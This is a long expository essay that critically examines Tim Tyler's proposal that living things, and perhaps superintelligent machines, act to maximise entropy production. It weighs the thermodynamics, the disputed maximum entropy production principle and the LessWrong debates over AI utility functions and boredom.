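# Tim Tyler's "God's Utility Function": Entropy Production as the Goal of Life and of Machines

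## What Tyler claimed and where the phrase comes from

"God's utility function" is a name for whatever living things look designed to maximise. The biologist Richard Dawkins used the phrase in 1995, and his answer was "DNA survival". Tim Tyler, who writes essays on evolution and machine intelligence, argued instead that living things act as if to maximise the production of entropy, which means roughly that they turn concentrated energy into waste heat as fast as they can. Tyler extended the idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, would probably have a competitive weakness if its builders gave it almost any other goal.

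Tyler publishes mainly on his own websites. The *Essays* index of one of them, Lotus Artificial Life, includes "Evolution is Good", "Memetic Takeover" and "The Singularity is Nonsense". He also commented often on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, two blogs that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. His argument is spread across a few short essays, a video transcript and many replies to critics.

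### Dawkins's question and his answer

Dawkins suggested treating organisms as an engineer treats an unfamiliar machine, whose purpose can often be worked out from what its parts do well. Tyler's *God's Utility Function*, the transcript of a video essay, quotes the key passage from *River Out of Eden* (1995), where Dawkins asks the reader to imagine that a "Divine Engineer" made living creatures, and then to infer what the Engineer was trying to maximise.

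The term "utility function" comes from economics, where it means a rule that scores each possible outcome, so that an agent can be described as choosing whatever has the highest expected score. An agent that scores an apple at 10, a pear at 4 and nothing at 0 will prefer a fair coin toss for the apple, worth 5 on average, to a certain pear. Writers on AI use the term for a machine's goals. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a utility function as something that "encodes value for states of affairs". Dawkins's use of the term requires only that organisms look as if someone designed them using such scores, even if no one did.

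The answer "DNA survival" fits the suffering in nature. Dawkins (1995), in *God's utility function*, a *Scientific American* article, described predators eating animals alive, parasites devouring them from within, and animals starving. If a time of plenty comes, the population grows until hunger returns, so the extra food supports more animals rather than making them more comfortable. An engineer who cared about welfare would have prevented much of this, but one who cared only about copies of DNA would have had no reason to. Dawkins did not believe in the Engineer, and he wrote that the universe has the properties one would expect if it had no design and no purpose.

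### Entropy, free energy and the second law

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's particles fit its visible state. Energy spread through a room can be arranged in many more ways than the same energy packed into one hot object, so entropy rises as energy spreads out. Entropy production is the rate at which a process creates entropy.

A short calculation shows where the new entropy comes from. A body that gives off heat loses entropy equal to the heat divided by its absolute temperature, and a body that takes in heat gains entropy by the same rule. Let 100 joules pass from a large body at 600 kelvin to a large body at 300 kelvin:

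100/300 − 100/600 = 0.33 − 0.17 = 0.17 joules per kelvin (to two places)

The cold body gains more entropy than the hot body loses, and the difference did not exist before.

Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as lifting a weight. An ideal engine running between these two bodies could have turned half of the heat, 50 joules, into work. If the heat leaks across instead, that work is lost, and the amount lost equals the new entropy multiplied by the temperature of the cold body (300 × 0.167 = 50). So when Tyler and his critics talk about organisms using up free energy, or "negentropy", they are describing entropy production in terms of lost capacity for work.

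Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never decreases. The orderliness of living things doesn't violate this law because they interact strongly with their surroundings, as *Discover* magazine points out in a discussion of creationist arguments. Kay (2002), in *Some observations about the second law and life*, distinguishes the entropy that a process generates from the total change in a system's entropy, which also includes entropy flowing in and out. A growing organism can lower its own entropy while continuously producing entropy, provided it exports enough.

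The second law rules out the reverse of the example above, since 100 joules flowing unaided from the cold body to the hot one would lower total entropy by 0.17 joules per kelvin. But it doesn't determine how fast heat flows from hot to cold. Suppose a thin glass rod carries the 100 joules across in an hour and a thick copper bar carries them in a second. Both create 0.17 joules per kelvin of entropy, the copper bar 3,600 times as fast, and the second law permits either. The principle of maximum entropy production (MEP) concerns that speed. According to this disputed principle, when energy can flow through a system in several ways, the system settles into the one that creates entropy fastest within its constraints. MEP could be false even if the second law always held.

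Tyler's critics sometimes missed the difference between maximum entropy production (MEP) and the second law of thermodynamics. In July 2011, Tyler commented on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), a LessWrong essay on why humans value novelty, that "our civilisation maximises entropy", and a long argument followed. A commenter called Ghatanathoah objected that, given the second law, anything an organism does raises entropy, which creates the illusion that it is trying to raise it. Tyler answered that MEP is "a whole different idea" from the second law and that maximising entropy is not the same as merely increasing it.

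Tyler was right about that, but the point makes his own task harder. He has to show that life increases entropy production as far as the constraints allow, not just that life produces entropy or that a living planet produces more of it than a dead one. Charles Lineweaver's *Darwinian Evolution as a Product of the Second Law* makes only the weaker claim that life increases entropy production.

### From "Bright Light" to "God's Utility Function"

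Tyler first set out the idea in "Bright Light", which he dates to 2002. Much of that essay concerns the maximum power principle, usually traced to Alfred Lotka in 1922, which holds that selection favours organisms that capture and use the most available energy. Tyler mentions maximum power, maximum dissipation and maximum entropy production together, as names for various ideas in one area.

The two ideas differ slightly. The ideal engine from the earlier example captures 50 joules of work and passes 50 joules of heat to the cold body, and at that stage it has created no entropy (50/300 − 100/600 = 0). The 0.17 joules per kelvin appear only when somebody uses the work and it ends up as heat at 300 kelvin. A commenter, apparently Tyler, argues in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces* that agents usually acquire power in order to do work, and doing work eventually generates entropy,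 so the two ideas "often make similar predictions". "Often" seems right, rather than "always", because an organism that stores the energy it captures scores well on power now and on entropy only later.

"Bright Light" also qualifies the claim. Tyler imagines a planet with two kinds of microscopic plant, one with better chlorophyll and one better at building structures. The builders may grow tall, shade out their rivals and win, although they use light less efficiently. He expects plants with both advantages to arise eventually and take over. He concludes that ecosystems do not always maximise their power throughput, and that the rule is best read as a long-term statistical tendency. Intelligence already has a role in this account, since living systems actively seek out sources of energy, and intelligent ones develop the technology to find and exploit more of them.

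The video essay connects these ideas to Dawkins's question. Tyler first observes that every genome comes with a body and a metabolism, so whatever multiplies DNA also multiplies energy users. This works for the number of energy users but less well for the amount of energy used, since a thousand dormant spores hold as many genomes as a thousand growing bacteria but dissipate almost nothing. He then appeals to the expected utility theorem, writing that if a system seems to maximise two quantities, one can look for a single "true" one. He chooses entropy production because it explains "roughly the same things" as DNA survival and much else, including flames and other self-organising systems without genes. On this view, genetics is an implementation detail, the mechanism by which organisms keep themselves going so that they can generate more entropy.

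The theorem adds little to the argument. It shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some single function. It can't distinguish between two candidates that rise and fall together, and the function could be a mixture of both. The remaining argument is that Tyler's principle is more general because it covers flames as well as living things. Whether that makes it an improvement on Dawkins depends on whether it accounts for living things roughly as well as he does.

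Entropy production does have the attraction, which DNA survival lacks, that a whole ecosystem can have one rate of it. Copies of fox DNA and copies of rabbit DNA are different quantities. In the exchange under *In Praise of Boredom*, someone pointed out that the fox's success is the rabbit's failure and asked what the two could jointly be maximising. Tyler replied, "entropy, as far as we can tell".

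Tyler is less clear about the period over which he measures entropy production. He often writes of maximising "entropy" when he means its production, and he does not always mean production at this moment. He told one critic that blowing things up is usually a poor way to maximise entropy in the long term, because explosions tend to destroy living systems that would have gone on to produce more. He makes a similar point in the video essay, where he notes that organisms lay down fat and build reservoirs against future shortages, while the physical mechanism that Roderick Dewar proposed for MEP does not take the future into account. So Tyler's quantity looks more like the total entropy produced over a long period than the rate of production at an instant. The two measures can favour opposite behaviour, since an organism that hoards resources scores badly on the instantaneous rate but may score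 very well on the long-term total.

The dates are only approximate. The Origin of Life's *Bright light*, the part of the 2002 essay on mechanisms, discusses Dewar's work, which began to appear in 2003, so Tyler must have revised the text later. The video essay's page cites a book from 2011 and lists another from 2013, but a first version is older. Tyler linked to the video essay, and to the later essay on superintelligence that cites it, in the LessWrong comments on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. That post was online by 30 January 2010, and the comments probably date from soon afterwards.

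In the same discussion, a reader complained that the name was confusing because two agents that value different genes have two utility functions, not one. Tyler said he meant something broader. He noted that the concept also went by "goal system zero", Richard Hollerith's label for a related proposal, which he did not much like. Tyler's latest names for it were "Shiva's goals" and "Shiva's values", after the Hindu god of destruction, creation and transformation.

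### A description, a prediction and some advice

Tyler's readers, and sometimes Tyler himself, confuse three claims that need different evidence. The first is that living things maximise entropy production, a description that physicists and ecologists could in principle test by measurement. The second is a prediction that machines with other goals will tend to lose out to rivals. The third is advice that people should hesitate before giving machines another goal, and no measurement would settle whether that advice is right.

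The prediction does not follow from the description. In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tyler grants that engineers could give intelligent machines "practically any utility function we like", and that a single sufficiently powerful agent could keep an arbitrary goal. But he warns that almost any departure from God's utility function is likely to be a weakness if that agent one day meets a competitor, such as an alien civilisation, whose goals depart from it less.

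This is hard to reconcile with the video essay, where Tyler says that a simple version of the principle applies to any irreversible system and calls it "a genuine universal utility function". If every such system maximised entropy production whatever its goals, no machine could depart from the rule, and there would be nothing to warn about. In the exchange under *In Praise of Boredom*, he tries to avoid this problem by looking at what a system leaves behind. Ecosystems use up every energy store they can reach. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine with one pointless aim, would presumably try to leave paperclips. On that reading, the universal principle allows exceptions, and the prediction is about how long they last.

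Despite the talk of handicaps, Tyler only asks people to think carefully about the long term before they settle on a utility function for superintelligent agents, especially if they mean to modify nature's. He worries that they might "permanently mess up our civilization's values". In the essay, he never tells engineers to program a machine to maximise entropy.

His comments from about 2010 to 2012 come closer to an endorsement, mostly because of the words he chose. He proposed sorting superintelligences into "healthy" ones, which carry out God's utility function, and "handicapped" ones, which also value other things. Oddly, he said the healthy ones value only their genes, by which he meant any small chunks of heritable information. This is nearer to Dawkins's answer than to his own. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he wrote that a civilisation without something like the useful, exploratory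 kind of boredom would probably be "rather screwed-up". Ghatanathoah took this as a moral judgement, which seems fair.

Ghatanathoah also asked whether Tyler would torture fifty children to death if, in return, aliens would blow up a distant star and so create a lot of entropy. Tyler replied that exploding suns is a bad way to maximise entropy, and later said that the discussion did not look worth his time. Another commenter asked him directly whether he was proposing that people ought to maximise entropy, and he did not answer.

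Other remarks suggest the opposite. Tyler called his contrast between ecosystems and paperclip maximisers a plain description and "not some kind of moral assertion". He denied advocating machines that are indifferent to humans and thought builders would be well advised to make devices that obey the law, although a machine that valued obedience to human law would count as handicapped by his own classification. The most telling remark is his response to the blogger Roko, who had suggested giving a machine the aims that serve almost any goal, such as gaining resources, as ends in themselves. Tyler regarded those aims as much the same thing as God's utility function, but he called the suggestion that machines should pursue them for their own sake "rather less sensible".

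## Whether living things maximise entropy production

Tyler gives two explanations of why living things should produce entropy as fast as their circumstances allow. The first is natural selection, an idea he takes from Lotka. It has some experimental support but leads to a weaker conclusion than Tyler wants. The second is a statistical argument by Roderick Dewar, which would also apply to lifeless systems, but critics have found serious errors in Dewar's proofs.

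### Selection for energy capture

Lotka wrote that the advantage goes to the organisms best at "directing available energy into channels favourable to the preservation of the species". In The Origin of Life's *Why?*, Tyler reads this as a race in which selection favours the organisms that reach an energy source first and use it most efficiently.

Tyler thinks something similar happens without genes. Some structures last longer than others, so an observer will mostly see the lasting ones. If structures need a flow of energy to last, the ones observed will be those that competed successfully for it. A strong vortex drains a weaker neighbour until the neighbour collapses. Streams compete for water, and the successful ones become rivers and gain tributaries, which Tyler describes as a very simple sort of reproduction. In a solution whose saturation fluctuates, small crystals dissolve completely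 while large ones survive.

Crystals fit Tyler's argument badly. A vortex disappears when its energy supply stops, but a finished crystal can sit in a sealed jar for years without dissipating anything. Persistence favours energy use only in things that need energy to persist, and even then it need not favour the fastest use. Suppose two mice eat the same amount of grain and one burns more of it keeping warm. The other has more left for offspring, so selection favours the mouse that produces entropy more slowly. Tyler could answer that this mouse's extra descendants will eat more grain in total, but that would be true only while there is more grain to find.

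*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) does show the competitive part of the mechanism in a lifeless system. The experiment connected two vials of silver flakes suspended in alcohol to the same voltage source, through a large resistor that limited the current. The voltage pulls the flakes into chains. Once a chain bridges the electrodes in one vial, current flows, the voltage across both vials collapses, and the flakes in the other vial can no longer assemble. In 14 of the 15 runs, only one vial ended up with a working chain. In the other run, at 300 volts, there was enough electricity for both vials to form one.

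The average run also produced about 98% of the maximum heat that Han and colleagues had calculated beforehand for the circuit. But any chain that conducts far better than the resistor will reach nearly 100%, and a piece of copper wire would do very well. The researchers prepared both vials in the same way and chance decided which chain formed first, so the winner was not the better of two designs.

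The experiment also raises the question of which system the principle applies to. A chain's own heating peaks when its resistance equals the resistor's. As its resistance falls further, the chain heats less while the circuit as a whole heats more, so by the end nearly all the entropy comes from the resistor. The chain therefore ends up near its minimum entropy production, while the whole circuit ends up near its maximum. Tyler does not say where to draw the system's boundary for an organism.

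Tyler's own counterexample, a tall plant that shades out a rival with better chlorophyll, shows that an organism can capture more energy than a rival while using it less well. In *More to life than power?*, he expects such cases to be rare and compares his rule to the second law, which small systems can also break occasionally. The comparison is too generous to his rule, because physicists can calculate the odds of a temporary violation of the second law, and those odds shrink exponentially as the system grows or the period lengthens. Tyler gives no estimate of how long a plant with both advantages will take to appear. It may never appear, since material that goes into a trunk can't also go into leaves.

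A commenter on LessWrong raised a stronger objection, that grazing animals keep much of the world's grassland and fertile ocean from photosynthesising, which lowers entropy production in the short term. Tyler replied that herbivores had extended life's reach underground and eventually led to oil drilling, international flights and nuclear power. The commenter also complained that the principle couldn't predict how much of the Earth's surface would be photosynthesising. Tyler answered that natural selection also helps with such questions without making them trivial. That is partly fair, but natural selection does predict that grazers will eat undefended plants whether or not this reduces the planet's entropy production, while Tyler's principle can explain grazing only by appealing to later consequences such as oil drilling.

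### Dewar's argument from counting paths

Dewar's mechanism does not require competition. In the video essay, Tyler explains it by saying that high-entropy states are more common than low-entropy ones, so a system that changes at random will probably move to a state of higher entropy. This is the standard explanation of the second law, which does not determine how fast entropy increases. Dewar counts the whole histories of a system instead of its states.

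Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, published in 2003, considers a system in a steady state, such as an atmosphere that the Sun heats at the equator and that loses heat at the poles. A microscopic path is a complete record of how every particle in the system moves over some period. Nobody can observe such a path, so Dewar assigns probabilities by a method due to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, which is to spread the probability as widely as the known facts allow. In mathematical terms, he maximises

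S = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each path and the sum runs over all paths, subject to what is known about the energy and matter in the system and crossing its boundary. He finds that a path's probability rises exponentially with the entropy it produces:

p ∝ exp(τσ/2k)

Here τ is the length of the period, σ is the path's average rate of entropy production and k is Boltzmann's constant. Paths that produce entropy quickly could be individually likely but few in number, so this alone doesn't establish the principle of maximum entropy production. Dewar therefore assumes that the number of paths increases with entropy production. If so, the steady state that the most paths can realise is the one that produces entropy fastest within the constraints.

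He illustrates this with a toy climate of two boxes, one equatorial and one polar. Sunlight enters only the equatorial box, some heat flows to the polar box, and both radiate to space. The flow produces no entropy if it is zero or if it carries half the heat, which brings the boxes to the same temperature. Entropy production peaks in between, when about 20% of the absorbed sunlight flows to the polar box as heat. MEP predicts that the real flow will be at that peak, without using any information about winds or ocean currents.

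From the 1970s, the climate scientist Garth Paltridge used this kind of reasoning to estimate how the Earth's atmosphere and oceans carry heat, and his results came close to the observed pattern. Dewar also cites successes with the climates of Mars and Titan, ocean circulation and crystal growth. Tyler singles out Hisashi Ozawa's work on turbulence and climate in *Meteorology*. Dyke and Kleidon (2010) called the principle "remarkably successful" at predicting states away from equilibrium in *The Maximum Entropy Production Principle*. But Paltridge (2009) wrote in *A Story and a Recommendation about the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* that it "has yet to become remarkable for its practical applications".

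The climate results support Tyler less than they seem to, because Paltridge maximised only the entropy produced by moving heat through air and water. He left out the much larger amount produced when the planet absorbs sunlight and re-emits it as infrared, an omission Dewar defends. But Tyler's leading examples, such as rainforest trees competing for height to degrade sunlight, concern the part Paltridge left out.

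### Errors in the proofs

Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, tested Dewar's assumption that the number of paths rises with entropy production. The test used a simple model in which something moves between sites by random steps forwards or backwards. A strong flow needs most of the steps to go the same way, and few sequences do that. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten steps, 252 have five steps each way, 45 have eight forward and two back, and only one has all ten forward. A stronger flow also produces more entropy, so the number of paths falls as entropy production rises. Near equilibrium, Dewar's 2003 argument then leads to minimum entropy production.

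Bruers also found that researchers were using one name for several principles. In a chain of two flows, maximising the entropy from one flow gives a different answer from maximising the total, much as in the silver circuit. He called the version Paltridge used an "unproven hypothesis".

Dewar had published another proof in 2005, meant to hold far from equilibrium, where living things are. Grinstein and Linsker (2007) found an error in it in *Comments on a derivation and application of the “maximum entropy production” principle*. Dewar approximated the probabilities of different flows with a bell curve centred on the average flow, then applied the same curve to the equal and opposite flows. The approximation is reliable only close to the average. A flow and its reverse can both be close to the average only if the average is near zero, which means near equilibrium.

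Dewar's proof requires two expressions to be equal. In Grinstein and Linsker's example, they are nearly equal when the flow is a tenth of its maximum (0.1003 and 0.1010), but far apart at nine tenths (1.47 and 4.74). Grinstein and Linsker showed that Dewar had not proved MEP far from equilibrium, not that it is false there. Dewar's account of Prigogine's theorem of minimum entropy production relies on the same faulty step. Tyler names that theorem as a rival to his own principle and sets it aside on Dewar's authority.

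Later work has not fixed the problems with the derivations. *Comment on an information theoretic approach* (2010) alleges a more basic fault in the analysis on which both of Dewar's papers depend. *The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem* (2011), which Dewar co-wrote, calls MEP a "conjecture" and offers a new heuristic argument for it. *Fact-Checking Ziegler’s Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime* (2013) is sympathetic to the general idea but says the existing derivations have "shaky foundations". When a LessWrong commenter questioned the constraints in Dewar's derivation, Tyler replied that most of the controversy looked like ignorance to him. His reply doesn't answer Grinstein and Linsker, who checked the derivation line by line.

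Dewar had meanwhile changed his mind about MEP. In *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm* (2009), he tentatively suggested that it is a procedure for turning physical assumptions into predictions, rather than a physical principle. If a prediction fails, the scientist should look for a missing assumption. This view may well be the best reading of the climate successes, but it is awkward for Tyler's claim that the "driving force" of biology now has a foundation in statistical mechanics, because a method of inference doesn't cause anything to happen.

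The principle still has defenders. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution* (2025) applies it to the whole history of life. *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, at least for one broad class of systems. It also contains a warning about the word "maximum". If nothing constrains the starting state, entropy production can be infinite for an instant as probability flows into an empty state, and no steady state can match that. Even Han and colleagues, who think their silver chains support a law of this kind, call the field "heavily debated" and the maximisation of entropy production "not generally accepted".

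### Leaving the time span open

Dewar's mechanism takes no account of the future, so Tyler treats it as a special case, for systems without brains, of a broader principle. Under that principle, organisms can save energy now to dissipate more later. But nobody has derived the broader principle, and Dewar's argument about steady states can't be extended to an animal fattening itself for winter.

The amendment also makes the claim much harder to test. If a critic points to coal from a forest that died 300 million years ago, a defender can reply that somebody will eventually burn it. When a commenter in the LessWrong exchange mentioned fossil fuels and acorns, the reply was roughly that organisms stockpile but also eat their stockpiles.

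Over a long enough time, the claim may have no content for a fixed store of energy. The glass rod and the copper bar from the earlier example create very different amounts of entropy over the first second but the same amount over an hour. Similarly, a lump of coal produces about the same total entropy whether someone burns it today or it oxidises slowly. Speed matters in the long run only if it changes how much energy life eventually reaches, for instance by catching sunlight that would otherwise reflect into space.

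Even with a fixed period, the claim is hard to test. Kay asked how anyone could test whether a system maximises entropy without knowing the maximum. A defender can always say that the rate a system reached was the highest its constraints allowed. Han and colleagues recognise this danger of circular reasoning, and they chose an electrical circuit because they could calculate its maximum rate before switching it on. To make his claim testable, Tyler would have to do the same for an ecosystem, specifying the period, boundary and constraints before measuring. He doesn't do this for any of his examples.

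### The Earth, the Moon and Venus

As one example, Tyler writes that the Earth "acts more like a black body than the moon" because its living systems degrade sunlight more effectively. A black body absorbs all the light that falls on it, but the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight and the Moon only about 11%, so the claim is wrong in the plain sense of the term.

Entropy production also depends on the temperature at which a body sends the energy back out. Leaving aside an extra factor for the entropy of radiation, which would raise all the figures by about the same proportion, the rate is roughly

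absorbed power × (1/emission temperature − 1/solar temperature)

Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, give 5,760 kelvin for the Sun's surface and 255 kelvin for the Earth as seen from space. At those temperatures the Earth sends out about 20 infrared photons for every photon of sunlight it absorbs. Sunlight at this distance from the Sun averages about 340 watts per square metre over a whole sphere, of which the Earth absorbs 238. That gives

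238 × (1/255 − 1/5760) = 0.89 watts per square metre per kelvin

The Moon absorbs more, about 303 watts per square metre, but it has no air or oceans to spread the heat, so most of the energy leaves from the hot ground around lunar noon. Energy that leaves at a high temperature carries less entropy. The table gives the result for both bodies, in watts per square metre per kelvin, under two simple assumptions.

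| | Each point radiates what it absorbs | Even temperature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Moon | 0.85 | 1.07 |

The real Earth is closer to the right-hand column and the real Moon to the left, so the Earth produces slightly more entropy, at 0.89 to 0.85. The gap is too small to rely on, since the Earth's temperature isn't really even and the lunar ground does store some heat. More importantly, the Earth's lead comes from wind and water carrying heat around, as they would on a lifeless planet with an ocean, and not from life. When the same assumption is applied to both, the Moon produces more entropy because it is darker. Life does affect the Earth's colour and atmosphere, but comparing the Earth with an airless rock can't show by how much.

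A LessWrong commenter suggested a better comparison by asking whether the Earth generates much more entropy than Venus. Tyler's reply did not address Venus. If Venus reflects 76% of sunlight and has an even temperature, the same formula gives about 0.65 for it, so the Earth produces roughly a third more per square metre even though Venus receives nearly twice as much light. Venus produces less because it has bright clouds of sulphuric acid. If it were as dark as the Earth, it would produce about 1.4. Although the difference appears to favour Tyler, it again depends on reflectivity, and the calculation does not show that life is responsible for it.

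Tyler's other example is technology, particularly ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, which he regards as a way of turning order into entropy even faster. *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution toward Multi-body Life* (2026) puts the entropy that humans produce outside their bodies at more than two thousand times what they produce inside. That seems far too high if it refers to energy use. A person runs on about 100 watts of food, and the world uses about 2,400 watts of energy per person, so the ratio is nearer 25. The world's total energy use is about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs around 6,000 times as much from the Sun. Human industry is an example of a species finding new energy to use, as Lotka would have expected, but so far it barely affects the planet's total.

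Comparing ecosystems on the same planet comes closer to isolating the effect of life. Schneider and Kay (1994), in *Life as a Manifestation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, which Tyler lists among his references, argued that ecosystems get better at degrading sunlight as they mature, and that mature ones should therefore look cooler to an infrared sensor. They reported airborne measurements that matched this prediction. The effect on entropy production is modest, since a watt radiated at 295 kelvin instead of 300 creates only about 2% more entropy. Schneider and Kay also framed their hypothesis in terms of destroying gradients, such as differences in temperature, partly to avoid the problems of defining entropy production away from equilibrium. Kay later insisted that a principle of maximum entropy production would predict "quite different phenomena". Their measurements support the view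 that life tends to degrade energy more thoroughly as it develops, but showing that it does so as fast as possible would also require working out how cool a forest could get.

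## Whether a tendency to produce entropy is a goal

Even if forests, and living things in general, produce entropy as fast as their circumstances allow, that would only be a law about what life does. A utility function describes what an agent aims for, and Tyler's warning about machines treats entropy production as an aim that a machine can share or lack. He therefore needs an argument for treating life's tendency as an aim, which he gives in a few lines of the video essay.

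### The "one true utility function"

Tyler's argument rests on three premises: living systems seem to maximise both entropy and the number of copies of their DNA, the expected utility theorem permits a search for one true quantity behind the two, and the more general candidate should be preferred.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s for agents that choose consistently between gambles. Such an agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not run in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Its preferences also must not flip when someone mixes the same third prize into both gambles, or jump when the odds change slightly.

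The single function that such an agent maximises can still combine several goals. Take a commuter who wants to save both time and money, and who values an hour at £10. Counting her time, a one-hour train for £8 costs her £18 and a two-hour bus for £3 costs her £23, so she takes the train. Her one utility function includes both time and money, and the theorem gives an observer no reason to say that money is her only real goal.

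A river or a rainforest doesn't choose between gambles, so it has no preferences for the theorem to represent. Natural selection comes closer to making such choices. Each sprouting seed of a desert plant might leave four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, with wet and dry years equally common. If every seed sprouts at once, the average is two per seed, but the line dies out in the first dry year. If half the seeds lie dormant, the average is only 1.5, yet the line grows by a quarter over one wet year and one dry year (2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25). Selection favours the plant with dormant seeds, as if the plant preferred one gamble to the other. This apparent preference is for long-run growth in copies of its genes, which is close to Dawkins's answer and can be calculated without considering heat.

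The premise about generality would also justify treating other physical principles as goals. Tyler himself mentions another candidate, the principle of least action. Roughly, it says that a moving object follows the path that minimizes a quantity called the action, which depends on the object's kinetic and potential energy. He thinks this principle doesn't overlap with his own, because it doesn't involve entropy, and he defers the question. But the particles in a rabbit obey it just as planets do. If generality settles the question, least action has a better claim to be God's utility function, but it is hard to see what anyone would learn about rabbits by calling it that.

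A broad law can be true of something without describing its goal. A computer playing chess turns electricity into heat whether it plays well or badly. The physics of that heat applies far more widely than anything in the chess program, but predicting the next move requires knowing that the program searches for ways to win.

Carl Shulman made a similar complaint in the thread under *In Praise of Boredom*. He wrote that doing almost anything increases entropy, and that calling this a utility function is like saying that falling objects value being closer to large masses. Tyler answered that MEP also explains falling, so the supposed preference for large masses is redundant. He thereby replaced one law with another without explaining why either is a preference. The claim that MEP explains falling is also doubtful, since a satellite in a frictionless orbit keeps falling around the Earth while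 producing essentially no entropy.

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter proposed that a process counts as optimisation only if its target can be changed. Natural selection can take a new direction when the environment changes, and a person who acquires new tastes will make new choices, but the commenter found it harder to imagine changing what counts as downhill for water. Tyler replied that water can find low points on any surface, presumably meaning that reshaping the ground would redirect it, and asked for a reference showing that optimisation requires a changeable target.

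On a loose definition of optimisation, Tyler has a point. But water that runs into a hollow stays there even if a deeper valley lies just over the rim, whereas a thirsty goat will climb out of a dry hollow to reach water. The goat puts up with a temporary loss because it expects something better, and this kind of behaviour makes it useful to speak of a goal. Tyler recognises part of the difference when he says that brains help organisms anticipate future events, but the goat is anticipating a drink rather than an increase in entropy.

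### Boredom as a means and as an end

Tyler's longest argument about entropy and values grew out of a disagreement over boredom. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong, listed boredom with sympathy and consciousness as qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* dates the original post to 18 January 2009. Tyler added his remark about civilisation and entropy on 27 July 2011. The argument about it came later, and one of Tyler's replies mentions "the 7 billion humans", so that reply probably dates from late 2011 at the earliest.

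Yudkowsky had a selective kind of boredom in mind. People shouldn't get bored with breathing or thinking, but they should get bored with playing the same level of a video game for ever, even if the pixels change colour slightly each time. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he argues that boredom first evolved to make animals explore, and that humans now value novelty for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser would explore only as far as this helped it to make paperclips. It would do a lot of research at first, then less as it made fewer discoveries, and it would keep repeating the best method it had found.

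A commenter whom others call Robin doubted that people are like this, since many seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for status. Others replied that even these people vary their meals and see different films at the cinema.

Tyler objected instead that any agent that searches efficiently avoids searching the same places again, so boredom is a "universal instrumental value", useful for almost any goal. In his view, Yudkowsky's machine stops getting bored only because it has nothing left to find.

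For example, a machine that makes 100 paperclips a day loses 100 if it stops for a day to test a new method. If the method has a 10% chance of raising output to 110 a day from then on, the test gains an average of one paperclip for each day that remains afterwards, so it is worth running if more than 100 days remain. Once the machine has tried the promising ideas and the chance of success has fallen to one in a thousand, a test is worth running only if more than 10,000 days remain.

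Tyler is right that a machine can explore without a separate desire for novelty, and Yudkowsky is right that such exploration ends when it no longer helps the machine reach its goal. Someone who valued novelty for itself might try a new method on the last day, even with no paperclips to gain. In an earlier exchange, apparently in February 2011, Yudkowsky accused Tyler of trolling and wrote that the mathematics of exploration does not give "anything like humanlike boredom". The calculation supports his claim about the mathematics, but Tyler fairly replied that human boredom is partly instrumental too. It varies with the task, and people mostly don't tire of food or sex.

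Tyler and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a future with only instrumental boredom would be worth. Yudkowsky had said in a recorded talk that people would regard it as "boring, worthless, valueless". Tyler complained that Yudkowsky had given little argument for this, and added that our civilisation maximises entropy, not paperclips, "which hardly seems much more interesting". He later explained that he hadn't meant to belittle human activity. He meant that a process with a simple target can produce vast complexity, including space travel and nanotechnology, much as the simple rules of Go lead to complicated games.

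This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a simple goal must produce a simple world. Yudkowsky didn't think that. He allowed that a paperclip maximiser might use complicated means, and he worried about what would be left when it had finished. Ghatanathoah, Tyler's main opponent in the thread, added that people don't want complexity for its own sake. They value many different things, and pursuing them all at once makes life complicated. They also go to some trouble to preserve historic places and beautiful landscapes, which is hard to reconcile with a civilisation that produces as much entropy as it can.

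### By-products and functions

The first person to reply to Tyler's remark about entropy, apparently Ghatanathoah again, argued that civilisation tries to maximise fun. Entropy might be a side effect, but to say that people act to maximise it was "as ludicrous as saying cows act to maximize atmospheric methane content". The commenter added that the researchers at ITER, the fusion reactor Tyler had used as an example, want cheap energy for people to enjoy and accept the entropy as an unfortunate consequence.

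Ghatanathoah also held that only a mind that forecasts the future can literally have a goal or maximise anything. That is too strict for biology. A reply that appears to be Tyler's points out that biologists say the purpose of a nose is to smell things, and that people can understand this without personifying nature. Biologists mean that animals have noses because ancestors that could smell left more descendants.

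But this sense of purpose still separates functions from by-products. Pumping blood is a function of the heart and the thumping noise is a by-product, even though the two always go together. An animal would do fine with a silent heart but would die if its heart thumped without pumping.

Entropy production looks more like the noise a heart makes than like its pumping. ITER's engineers would welcome getting the same electricity with half the waste heat, but would have failed if they got twice the heat and no electricity. Selection likewise favours organisms that waste less energy, such as the mouse that burned less grain to keep warm. Ghatanathoah suggested that if life must have a metaphorical goal, lowering entropy locally would be a better one, because organisms build and maintain ordered structures. Tyler objected that nobody had turned this into a formal principle. But it does better than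 his own candidate on the heart test, since an organism that loses its internal order dies.

Tyler's best answer to the side-effect objection was that selection favours destroying energy sources because this keeps them from competitors. The argument has some merit, since a tree that shades its neighbours gains from their loss. But an organism can keep a resource from its rivals without dissipating it. A squirrel that buries a nut where no other squirrel will find it deprives its rivals as surely as one that eats the nut, and the nut's energy remains available for later use.

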